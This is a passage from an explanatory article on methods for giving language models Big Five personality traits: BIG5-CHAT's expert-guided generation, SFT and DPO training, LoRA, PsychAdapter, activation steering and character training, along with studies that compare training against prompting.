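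Suppose the reply so far is "Tonight I'm going to", and the only options are "rest", "celebrate" and "dance". The larger model gives them logits of (2.0, 1.5, 0.5), so on its own it would choose "rest". The extraversion expert, set to high, gives them (0, 2, 1). Half of that is (0, 1, 0.5), and the sum is

(2.0, 1.5, 0.5) + (0, 1, 0.5) = (2.0, 2.5, 1.0).

"Celebrate" now has the highest score, so the reply uses "celebrate". Its probability has risen from 33% to 55%, while that of "rest" has fallen from 55% to 33%. The larger model still has most of the influence over the choice. If it had given "rest" a score of 4, the expert would not have changed the choice.

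Running a second model for every token is slow. *DExperts* (2021), which introduced this kind of steering, reports that it takes two to three times as long as using the base model alone. Li and colleagues only had to do this while making the dataset. They could then use the finished dialogues to train other models, which run without the expert.

However, their formula leaves out half of the original method. DExperts pairs each expert with an anti-expert, a model trained on the opposite kind of text, and subtracts the anti-expert's logits:

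z = z_base + α × (z_expert − z_anti-expert),

where α sets the strength. The subtraction cancels whatever the two have in common. In the example, suppose a model trained on the posts of introverts gives the three words logits of (0, 2, 0). It likes "celebrate" exactly as much as the extraverted expert does, perhaps because people on Facebook are always celebrating something. The difference between the two is (0, 0, 1), half of it is (0, 0, 0.5), and the total becomes (2.0, 1.5, 1.0). The reply goes back to "rest". What changed the word in the first calculation was the style of Facebook and not extraversion.

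Without an anti-expert, pushing the model towards a trait also pushes it towards Facebook writing in general and the habits of a smaller model. Li and colleagues' article describes a "scaled difference" between the expert and the base model, but the formula beside it only adds the two. An anti-expert would have been easy to get, since each expert could already write at the opposite level of the trait.

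### Do the replies show the right trait?

Li and colleagues checked the expert generators before checking the dialogues. They set aside 1,000 posts from PsychGenerator, had the experts complete each one from its first five words, and used their classifier to judge whether the completion showed the intended trait level. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o-mini to do the same task. In an easier task, a prompted model wrote a whole new post on the same topic as the original instead of continuing its opening. The table shows the percentage of posts in which the classifier found the intended level.

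| Writer | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert generators, completing a post | 82.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, completing a post | 64.0 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing a new post | 65.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, writing a new post | 66.0 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 78.2 |

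The experts are 21 points ahead on the shared task. They lead the models that wrote new posts by about two points, all of which come from openness. GPT-4o-mini averages 81.9 on the other four traits, and the experts average 79.9.

The comparison also favours the experts. The classifier that judges them was trained on the same collection of labelled posts as they were. If the labels reflect how one program scores openness, the experts had hundreds of thousands of examples to learn that scoring from, while GPT-4o-mini saw a single post. Li and colleagues object to a similar circularity in persona prompts.

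Human judges give some independent support. Two graduate students who knew the Big Five compared 200 pairs of posts without knowing which system had written which. They judged the experts' posts more expressive of the trait than GPT-4o-mini's completions in 79.25% of cases and less expressive in 18.75%. Compared with the newly written posts, the experts' posts were judged more expressive in 66.5% of cases and less expressive in 14.25%. The students had not learned the same patterns as the classifier, so the experts' advantage is probably real. In the second comparison, it may even be larger than the classifier's scores suggest.

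Two graduate students compared 200 dialogue replies from BIG5-CHAT with replies that Llama 3 70B wrote without an expert model, using a one-line prompt that named the trait and its level.

| Judged on | BIG5-CHAT better | Equal | BIG5-CHAT worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing the trait | 50.3% | 39.8% | 10.0% |
| Realism | 47.8% | 42.3% | 10.0% |

When the students had a preference, they chose BIG5-CHAT about five times out of six. They agreed with each other moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 for expression and 0.55 for realism.

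So the expert generators do improve on a bare prompt. But a one-line prompt is about the weakest comparison available, and the students never saw replies from a model given a detailed description or a list of adjectives. They also never saw replies written by a person, so their judgments help in choosing between the two methods but don't show how close either comes to human conversation. There were also only two students, and Li and colleagues advise caution with the ratings of the posts because the judges weren't experts in psychology.

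### How much of the person is left?

Li and colleagues print all ten replies to one scenario, and these give a better idea of the dataset than the averages do. In the scenario, Sharif tells Karis he is glad he could help with a difficult situation and asks how she is feeling. The highly extraverted Karis calls him a lifesaver and suggests a drink. The introverted one feels drained and wants to go back to her room. The highly conscientious one proposes to review what happened and learn from it, though few people do that so soon after being rescued. The highly open one calls Sharif "a true friend and muse" and is already planning an art project.

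The traits are easy to recognise, but the ten replies sound like the work of one writer. Seven open with "Thanks, Sharif", and five contain "I'm feeling much better now". The open Karis and the extraverted one both say "lifesaver". The replies have the polite, tidy voice of a chat assistant with a different theme added each time, and none sounds like the person who wanted a can of frosting.

The method makes this likely. The larger model determines most of the wording, and greedy decoding repeatedly picks its most predictable phrases. Each scenario has exactly one introverted reply, whereas two real introverts would answer Sharif differently. The scenarios also limit the content. Anime is unlikely to come up in a conversation about being rescued, so the dataset is unlikely to include the link between anime and introversion.

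Some differences between people still appear in the statistics. Replies at high extraversion average 57 tokens and those at low extraversion 51, which fits the idea that extraverts talk more. Replies at high openness use 17,245 different words in total, compared with 12,350 at low openness. These patterns agree with research on people, though a good persona prompt might produce them too.

The example also raises the question of how much of the personality comes from the experts. According to Li and colleagues, the base model writes the first five words of a text before the expert starts to influence it. With greedy decoding, the same input always produces the same five words. Yet the disagreeable Karis begins, "Save it, Sharif." Either the expert influenced the text earlier, or the base model already had an instruction to be disagreeable. If it had such an instruction, part of BIG5-CHAT's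 personality comes from a persona prompt, the method it was supposed to improve on.

The human contribution is therefore several steps away from the finished reply. People answered questionnaires, and a program probably learned to estimate traits from their words. Its estimates were then used to sort other people's Facebook posts. A small model imitated those posts and influenced the wording of a large model's reply to a line written by GPT-3.5. The result is more human-grounded than dialogue from a prompt alone, because real posts influenced the choice of words. But it is still synthetic text, and calling it "real human data" without qualification would be misleading.

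### Who is missing?

The people who wrote the posts are also unusually young, with a median age of 22. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the collection leans towards young people who are comfortable with technology, and that it may underrepresent older people, non-English speakers, and people with little internet access.

Other corpora have similar gaps. The Essays come from students. PANDORA covers Reddit users and has ages for only about 2,300 of them. The blogs that Vu and colleagues used date from August 2004. About 43% of the bloggers were aged 13 to 17, 42% were 23 to 27, and the remaining 15% were 33 to 47.

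A skewed sample matters more because the same trait can look different in different people. Vu and colleagues trained a version of PsychAdapter that takes an age as well as a level of depression. When depression was set high and age low, it generated complaints about an annoying brother and a father's taste in music. With the same level of depression and a high age, it generated text about noisy neighbours' children and a daughter in hospital. The ages in its training data were estimates too, and these are only selected examples, but the difference is what one would expect between people at different stages of life.

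How a trait appears in text also depends on the website. Vu and colleagues compared model versions trained on tweets and on blogs. The disagreeable tweets were full of swearing, while the disagreeable blog posts stayed fairly polite. Hard work came up in the conscientious text of both, but going to the gym came up only in the tweets.

A model that learns a trait from such text also picks up characteristics of the writers' age group and the conventions of the site. This may be harmless in a chatbot for students, but it is a serious problem in a simulated population, because a 70-year-old character with high neuroticism could end up with the worries of a 22-year-old.

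## How is a trait trained into a model?

Li and colleagues used their 100,000 dialogues to train two sizes of Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They tried two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Developers also use both methods for many other purposes, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

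### Reproducing a reply

In SFT, the training program gives the model a prompt and works out how probable the model finds each token of the example reply. It then calculates a loss, a number that is high when the reply is improbable:

L_SFT = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the *t*-th token of the reply, and *y_<t* are the tokens before it. Suppose a reply has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22 = 2.53, and most of it comes from the second token, which has the lowest probability. The program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. If the second token's probability rises to 0.4, the loss falls to 1.83.

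Over thousands of examples, the model learns whatever the replies have in common. The loss weights every token equally, so a model trained on the extraverted replies learns to open with "Thanks, Sharif" just as it learns to suggest a drink.

### Preferring one reply to another

BIG5-CHAT suits DPO well because every scenario has a high and a low reply for each trait. To train for high openness, Li and colleagues marked the reply high in openness as preferred and the reply low in openness as rejected. To train for low openness, they reversed the labels.

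The DPO loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]).

The preferred reply is *y⁺* and the rejected one is *y⁻*. π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Each log-ratio therefore measures how much more or less likely a reply has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two log-ratios. Li and colleagues set β to 0.1.

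At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred reply and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred reply is now about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is now about 0.554, only a fifth lower, even though the model's preferences have changed a lot. With a β this small, training can move the model far from the original before the loss levels off.

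Training on pairs of replies removes some of what SFT teaches by accident. The extraverted and introverted replies to Sharif both begin with "Thanks, Sharif". These shared opening words change both log-ratios by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels them. Subtracting the anti-expert in DExperts has a similar effect. Habits that appear later in the two replies to Sharif cancel only roughly, because the words before them differ.

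The subtraction also means that DPO can reduce the loss while making both replies, including the preferred one, less likely than they were before training. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred reply and −4 for the other give the same gap of 3 and the same loss of 0.554.

### Training a few added weights

Changing all 70 billion weights of the larger Llama would take far more memory than a university laboratory usually has. Li and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. A model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with

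W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A,

where *A* and *B* are long and thin, and only they change during training. The number *r*, called the rank, is their shorter side, and α scales their effect. Take a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which holds about 4.2 million numbers. At rank 8, *A* and *B* together hold 32,768, or 0.8% as many. Such a small addition can't store much new knowledge, but a change of manner probably doesn't need much.

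Li and colleagues added LoRA matrices to every layer of the model and stored the frozen weights in a compressed form to save memory. Each run went through the training data once (one epoch) and took about 24 hours on four Nvidia A6000 graphics cards, which is little computing by the standards of the field. The 24 hours don't include making the dataset. For the smaller expert generators, they adjusted all eight billion weights instead of using LoRA.

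### The label in the prompt

The trained models were still given a persona prompt during both training and testing. It read "You are a person with the following Big Five personality trait", followed by the trait and its level, such as "extraversion - high". So the models learned how to respond to that prompt.

The label is necessary if a model learns both levels of a trait. For the same message from Sharif, half of the extraversion pairs favour the outgoing reply and half favour the withdrawn one, so without a label they would pull the weights in opposite directions. To make a model permanently extraverted, a developer would have to train it on the outgoing replies alone and leave out the label.

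An extra test by Li and colleagues suggests that much depends on the label. They gave the trained 70-billion-parameter model a demonstration prompt, which doesn't name the trait. The SFT model averaged 4.2 for high levels and 2.1 for low ones on the BFI, close to the untrained model's 4.1 and 2.2. The unfamiliar format may have put the trained model at a disadvantage, but training seems to have mainly sharpened the response to the label, which would make these models more similar to prompted ones than their training implies.

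### Trait scores as an input

PsychAdapter replaces the label with a score for each of the Big Five traits, measured in standard deviations from the average. The input (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) specifies very high extraversion with everything else average, and (3, 0, −3, 0, 0) specifies very high openness and very low extraversion. Scores can also be fractions, such as 0.7. Vu and colleagues released PsychAdapter as a preprint in 2024 and published the journal version in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026.

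A language model has no place to put five such numbers. Gemma 2B, one of the models that Vu and colleagues adapted, represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers, and it recalculates that list in each of its 18 layers. PsychAdapter therefore learns a matrix for each layer that stretches the scores to the right length:

h_l = p × W_l.

*p* is the list of five scores, *W_l* has five rows and 2,048 columns, and *h_l* is the result for layer *l*. If the extraversion row begins (0.2, −0.1), an extraversion score of 3 adds (0.6, −0.3) to the first two numbers in *h_l*, and a score of −3 adds (−0.6, 0.3). The model treats *h_l* as if it belonged to an invisible token at the start of the text. Later tokens can draw on earlier ones in every layer, so the scores can affect each word the model writes. Every layer has such a matrix except the last, where it would have no effect.

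Training works as in SFT, except that the model receives the estimated scores of a tweet or blog post instead of a prompt and learns to reproduce the post. Half the tweets had 12 words or fewer, and Vu and colleagues cut the blog posts to a little over 30 words. PsychAdapter therefore learned to write short posts and to finish sentences such as "I like to...", and it would need more training to hold a conversation.

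Vu and colleagues stress that their matrices add only 55,296 numbers to a model with two billion. They also trained LoRA weights, which make up more than 99% of what they trained. Together, the two parts come to 0.39% of the model, or several million numbers. The LoRA weights stay the same whatever the scores are, so much of what they hold is probably how to write like a 2004 blogger or a Twitter user.

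To test the method, two psychologists with doctorates read groups of five texts, each group written at −3, 0 or +3 on one trait, and tried to match each group to its level. They were right 87.3% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When every text began with "I like to", they were right 91.0% of the time. Two mental-health experts did the same task for depression and life satisfaction and averaged 96.7%.

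The traits clearly show in the texts, but this test was easy. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about one text in 740 lies above +3, so the psychologists were comparing extremes. They could also compare the three groups with one another, which is easier than judging one alone. Vu and colleagues then tested five levels, 1.5 standard deviations apart, and used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Its answers matched the intended level in 67.6% to 77.0% of cases, depending on the trained model and the opening words, compared with 20% for guessing.

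GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million weights, did at least as well in that test as Llama 3 8B, which is ten times its size. With persona prompts, larger models usually do much better than small ones, because a prompt relies on what the model has already learned about people. PsychAdapter seems to learn the traits from the posts.

Vu and colleagues argue that a prompt can't control a trait as finely as a continuous score can, because prompts are made of separate words. They may be right, but accuracy of about three-quarters on five widely spaced levels doesn't establish this. A model can take 0.7 as an input and still produce text that readers can't distinguish from its text at 0.5. Vu and colleagues also didn't run the same test on a prompted model, and Serapio-García and colleagues had already produced nine levels with adjectives and qualifiers.

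### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. It works on the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes a text. At a chosen layer, the program adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector *v*, to the activations *h*:

h′ = h + α × v.

The developer chooses the strength α. A positive value strengthens the trait, a negative value weakens it, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

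The best-known version is persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including researchers at the AI company Anthropic, introduced in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. From that it produces one group of replies that show the trait and another that don't. It then averages the activations in each group and subtracts:

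v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

For instance, if an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for replies with the trait and (1, 2) for replies without it, the vector would be (2, −1). Adding half of this vector to an activation of (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the average for replies with the trait. Developers can also use such vectors to watch for unwanted changes in a model. The textbook describes later work that built ten of them, one for each end of each Big Five trait.

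This method uses no labelled human writing, so the vector reflects the model's own representation of the trait, as a persona prompt does. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) wanted something closer to a psychological scale. Surveying many people was too expensive, so they had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. They then looked for the direction in the activations that best predicted the characters' scores.

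Frising and Balcells showed the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to pick the five that fitted it best. With the best of their vectors, its choices moved steadily from introverted to extraverted as they raised the steering strength, α. Beyond 0.4 in either direction, the output turned to gibberish. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect, and the model followed the description. In free writing, such as an account of a difficult decision, they saw little change.

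That last failure may have occurred partly because they added the vector only at the final token of the prompt, so its influence on a long answer had to carry over from there. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, added theirs at every token the model generated.

Hoppe and colleagues mainly wanted to set several traits at once. Adding one vector shifts the activations in all later layers, so a second vector learned from an unshifted model may no longer point in the right direction. They therefore learned the vectors one at a time, each on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors had shifted by random amounts. The table shows their attempt to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower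 probability, so a higher number usually means less fluent writing.

| Llama 3 8B | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors learned separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors learned in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The sequence clearly helps, but it still raised perplexity by 46%, just under the 50% limit that Hoppe and colleagues had set. GPT-4 assigned the personality scores by judging answers of under 15 words to the BFI's own items, so the scores don't show whether steering works in free conversation.

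These vectors also drew on human-grounded data. Hoppe and colleagues learned them from BIG5-CHAT, using about 10,000 examples per trait. Steering can therefore be combined with human data, since developers can learn a vector from whatever text they have.

### Characters written down in advance

Companies that build assistants also use character training, which starts from a written description of the character they want. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic does this with a form of Constitutional AI, in which a model compares replies against written principles and its choices become training data. The traits Anthropic has named include curiosity and open-mindedness. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a document that lists the behaviour it wants. Neither company has published its full procedure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the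 training text was written by people.

Maiya and colleagues built a public version. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a deliberately malicious one. One of the humorous assistant's statements is that it isn't afraid to tease people gently.

The training then has two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions in character, with the constitution in its prompt. The smaller model being trained answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO treats the larger model's answers as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. Maiya and colleagues also added a small SFT term for the preferred answers, which should help keep those answers from becoming less likely.

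In the second stage, the smaller model writes its own training text. It answers ten questions about itself 1,000 times each and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and is then trained on the results with SFT. This is meant to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For example, a version of Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote in its biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", and two copies of a sarcastic model discussed in detail how to watch paint dry.

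The important difference from BIG5-CHAT is that the smaller model learns to answer in character without ever having the constitution in its prompt. Training therefore puts the effect of a persona prompt into the model's weights. People write the constitution and some of the questions, but no one needs to collect text from real introverts or optimists.

To check the result without a questionnaire, Maiya and colleagues asked each model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and reply in that style without naming its choice. A judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the same constitution had made the models much more alike. But GLM 4.5 Air had also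 written the preferred answers, and it may detect a trait such as sarcasm more readily in its own style of writing than in a person's.

### What each route costs and allows

| Route | Main cost | How to undo it | Access needed | Combining traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or DPO on BIG5-CHAT | Making the dataset, then a day on four cards per run | Remove the LoRA matrices | Weights | One trait at a time so far |
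| PsychAdapter | Posts with estimated scores, then training | Remove the adapter and its LoRA weights | Weights | Any mix of five scores |
| Activation steering | Contrasting texts for each trait | Set α to 0 | Activations during every reply | Possible, at some cost in fluency |
| Character training | A constitution, a larger model and two rounds of training | Remove the LoRA matrices | Weights | One complete character per run |

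Frising and Balcells rank these methods from training, which is expensive and robust, through steering, to prompts, which are cheap and fragile. They are roughly right about cost. Hoppe and colleagues ran all their main experiments on a single gaming card. But in Frising and Balcells' own experiment, a description in the prompt completely overrode steering, which doesn't fit their ranking on robustness. Maiya and colleagues report that their trained characters held up better than prompts or steering when users tried to break them.

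Hoppe and colleagues also argue that training can't handle combinations of traits, because every mixture of high and low traits would need its own model, which means 32 models for five traits. The argument holds for character training and for models with one fixed trait, but PsychAdapter avoids this problem by taking the whole profile as an input. Li and colleagues think their method could also handle combinations if several expert generators influenced each reply, though they chose to study single traits.

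All of these changes are easy to reverse as long as the developer keeps the additions separate. Once someone merges LoRA matrices into the original weights and passes on only the result, a user can no longer remove them. Setting all five of PsychAdapter's scores to zero produces text like that of an average blogger or Twitter user rather than the original model's replies, because the LoRA weights are still active.

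The choice of method often depends on access to the model. A customer of a closed model can't read or change its activations, and can train it only if the company offers that as a service. For other developers, the choice depends on how many personalities they need. A company with one assistant can train one character carefully. A researcher who wants 10,000 simulated people with different profiles needs a single model that takes the profile as an input, and for now that means using a prompt, PsychAdapter or steering.

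## Does training beat prompting in direct comparisons?

Training a personality into a model takes more work than describing it in a prompt, so a developer needs a reason to expect a better result. The studies that compare the two directly don't agree. Li and colleagues found that models trained on BIG5-CHAT gave slightly more extreme questionnaire answers than prompted models did. When Krabbe and Shi trained models on forum posts and dialogue, the intended personalities became harder to recognise. *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) reports clear gains over prompting, but much of its method's control seems to come from questionnaire answers generated by a formula, without any human writing.

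### Small gains at the low end

Li and colleagues set one trait at a time to high or low, gave the model the BFI and the IPIP-NEO, and repeated each test five times. The table shows scores averaged over the five traits. SFT and DPO are the two ways of training on BIG5-CHAT, and the one-line prompt is "You are a person with high extraversion" or its equivalent for another trait or level.

| Model and method | BFI, set high | BFI, set low | IPIP-NEO, set high | IPIP-NEO, set low |
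|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, demonstration prompt | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B, one-line prompt | 5.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, SFT | 5.0 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, DPO | 5.0 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, one-line prompt | 4.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 4.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

On the larger model, the one-line prompt already reaches the top of the scale, so training can only improve the low scores, which it lowers by 0.2 or 0.3 points. On a nine-item scale, 0.3 points is equivalent to about three answers moving by one step. The averages varied by 0.1 or less when Li and colleagues repeated the test, so the difference is probably not due to chance in sampling the answers. But every repeat used the same prompt and the same trained model. Rewording the prompt or training the model again might have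 changed the scores by more.

On the smaller model, the results differed widely between traits, which the averages don't show. When set to low extraversion, the model scored 1.9 on the BFI with the one-line prompt, 2.7 after SFT and 2.5 after DPO, so training worked less well than prompting. Training worked much better for low agreeableness, where the model scored 1.2 after SFT and 1.0 after DPO, compared with 2.4 with the prompt.

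The oddest result is that DPO's apparent effect on neuroticism in the small model depended on the questionnaire. On the BFI, the model scored 3.5 when set high and 1.1 when set low. On the IPIP-NEO, it scored 3.8 and 3.7, as if the setting had almost no effect.

The trained models were prompted too, so the comparison is between a prompt alone and a prompt plus training. The prompts also differed slightly, in that only the trained models' prompt mentioned the Big Five by name. This could matter a little, since the phrase probably appears in a lot of text about personality tests.

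Li and colleagues also tested the models on free writing. The models replied to SODA scenarios that weren't in the training data, and Li and colleagues used their classifier to check whether the replies showed the intended trait. The DPO models did significantly better than the prompted ones, while the SFT models did about as well as the prompted ones. The SFT result is rather surprising, because the classifier was trained on the same Facebook posts as the expert generators behind BIG5-CHAT, which should have given both kinds of training an advantage.

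### Is a more extreme score a better one?

In this comparison, the best method is the one with scores closest to 5 and 1. That is a reasonable test of whether a model follows an instruction to be extraverted, but a poor test of whether it resembles an extravert. To average 5.0 on the BFI, a person would have to agree strongly with every ordinary item for the trait and disagree strongly with every reversed one, and few people are that consistent.

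BIG5-CHAT's own labels correspond to milder scores. A post is labeled "high" if its score is in the top third of the collection, and on a bell curve the top third averages about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean. If people average 3.3 on a trait, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the top third would average about 4.2 and the bottom third about 2.4.

The demonstration prompt comes closest to those numbers, with 4.1 and 2.2, although it looks like the worst method in the table. This may be only because ten example dialogues had a weak effect on the model, so the match doesn't prove that the method is realistic. Still, the ranking depends on the goal. A researcher who wants to simulate a population that includes ordinary introverts might prefer this method to one that makes the model answer every question in the most introverted way possible.

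Li and colleagues offer separate evidence of realism, based on how the traits correlate with one another. The scores in the table are not evidence for or against realism.

### How strong was the prompt?

A one-line prompt is a weak baseline, but Li and colleagues also tested three richer prompts and report the results in an appendix. One came from Jiang and colleagues' work on Personality Prompting. Another was a description of about 50 words that GPT-4o wrote when given only the trait and its level. The third was a list of adjectives, such as "friendly, extraverted, talkative, bold" for high extraversion.

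The next table shows the distance between the average high score and the average low score. The largest possible distance is 4.

| Method | 70B, BFI | 70B, IPIP-NEO | 8B, BFI | 8B, IPIP-NEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Description by GPT-4o | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| List of adjectives | 4.0 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
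| SFT | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The prompt from Jiang and colleagues equals or beats both kinds of training in all four columns. On the IPIP-NEO with the smaller model, all three richer prompts are well ahead of training. If these prompts count, the claim that training outperforms prompting on these questionnaires is wrong.

Li and colleagues set them aside because they contain many words that also appear in the questionnaires, which makes the test circular. The objection is partly fair. Li and colleagues mark the overlapping words in the adjective lists, and for high neuroticism these include "tense", "nervous", "anxious" and "depressed".

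However, the overlap doesn't account for everything. Li and colleagues mark no overlapping words in the list for low agreeableness, yet with that list the larger model scored 1.1 on the BFI's agreeableness scale, compared with 1.6 after SFT and 1.8 after DPO. The list does contain "selfish", which overlaps in meaning with "unselfish" in one BFI item. But any good description of a disagreeable person will overlap in meaning with a good test of disagreeableness, so excluding such descriptions would leave only prompts that give the model very little information.

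Excluding the richer prompts also doesn't show that training works better. If the questionnaires can't distinguish a real trait from an echo of the prompt, all the methods need a different kind of test. The human ratings of BIG5-CHAT replies could have been that test, but the only prompt they included was one line long.

Better models may not need the richer prompts. With the one-line prompt, GPT-4o-mini averaged 5.0 and 1.3 on the BFI, the same as Llama 3 70B after SFT. On the IPIP-NEO it was somewhat behind, at 4.9 and 1.6.

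### Training on forum posts

Krabbe and Shi scored conversations instead of questionnaires, which avoids echoed wording. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, two small open-weight models, on about 582,000 examples. Most were posts from the Kaggle Myers-Briggs collection, which has 50 posts each from 8,675 people. About 13% were lines from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

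Each model had two trained versions, one with smaller LoRA matrices and one with larger. Every version, trained or untrained, wrote 225 dialogues, 15 for each combination of three scenarios and five pairs of Myers-Briggs types. Three other language models judged which type each speaker was meant to have.

The table gives the judges' F1 scores, which combine how many of a judge's labels were right with how many of the true cases it found. With two roughly equal groups, F1 is close to the share of correct answers, and guessing gives about 0.5.

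| Dimension | Ministral, untrained | Ministral, small / large LoRA | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, small / large LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion or extraversion | 0.595 | 0.462 / 0.446 | 0.530 | 0.455 / 0.425 |
| Intuition or sensing | 0.607 | 0.486 / 0.517 | 0.596 | 0.525 / 0.543 |
| Feeling or thinking | 0.820 | 0.738 / 0.729 | 0.791 | 0.777 / 0.758 |
| Judging or perceiving | 0.758 | 0.633 / 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.672 / 0.668 |

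All 16 scores for the trained models are lower than those for the matching untrained models. Krabbe and Shi checked each difference with McNemar's test, which counts the cases that the judges got right for only one of the two models, and 15 of the 16 differences were significant. The test assumes that the speakers are independent, but they weren't fully independent, because two of them share each dialogue and only five pairs of types took part. The significance is therefore somewhat overstated, but the direction is very consistent.

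On introversion and extraversion, the judges did worse than chance with the trained models and not much better than chance with the untrained ones. The scenarios may be part of the reason. In the supermarket argument over masks, all three judges labelled "Hey! Put that thing back up!" as extraverted because it was direct, but an introvert in that argument would have to be direct too.

### How much can the judges tell us?

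The judges often disagreed. Krabbe and Shi measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Researchers often want at least 0.8 before they draw firm conclusions, and alpha was lower than that for every model on every dimension. On intuition and sensing, it was between 0.02 and 0.16, which is too low for that row of the table to be useful. For example, one speaker says that six months ago he wouldn't have believed that everyone would have to wear masks. Two judges read this as intuition because it imagines a hypothetical, and the third read it as sensing because it concerns a practical matter in the present.

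Disagreement between the judges can't explain the rest of the pattern, however. Random mistakes would have moved all the scores towards 0.5 and shrunk the gap between trained and untrained models. The judges also agreed much more on feeling and thinking, where alpha was 0.62 for the untrained Ministral and 0.69 for the untrained Qwen, than on intuition and sensing. The trained models still did worse on feeling and thinking, by only one to three points for Qwen but by eight or nine for Ministral.

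A more serious worry is that the judges may share a bias. All three are Qwen or Mistral models, from the same families as the models that wrote the dialogues, and their instructions described each type with a few keywords. An untrained model playing an introvert probably relies on much the same associations with introversion as the judges do. A model trained on forum posts may write more like an actual introvert on a forum, and so be harder for the judges to recognise. Human judges who knew real people of each type might have disagreed with the models, but the study had none.

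The data are a better explanation for the poor results. The forum posts aren't written as replies. DailyDialog has replies but no personality labels, so Krabbe and Shi trained a classifier on the forum posts and used it to label the dialogues. Each line of dialogue got a type because its wording resembled posts by people who said they had that type. Similar wording is weak evidence of personality, and many everyday lines contain no evidence of it.

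The forum data also affected the style of the generated dialogue. One speaker says goodbye with "Love you lots!", which Krabbe and Shi say would be far more common on social media than at work. They list this mismatch as a limitation. They also note that they varied only the size and scaling of the LoRA matrices, so a different training setup might have done better.

Training did make Qwen's dialogues less repetitive, raising the share of distinct word pairs from 0.43 to about 0.55. The share of text in English also rose, from 88% to 92%. Ministral already wrote almost entirely in English before training, and its share of distinct word pairs hardly changed.

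So the experiment shows that labelled text by real people can be worse than what the model has already learned about personality types, but it doesn't rule out that training can work. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that student essays did not help models match a whole trait profile.

### A prompt made of numbers

Cho and Cheong designed Big5-Scaler, the prompt that gives a model its trait scores as numbers. With Hongyeob Kim, they have since built FATE-5, which replaces the written prompt with a learned one.

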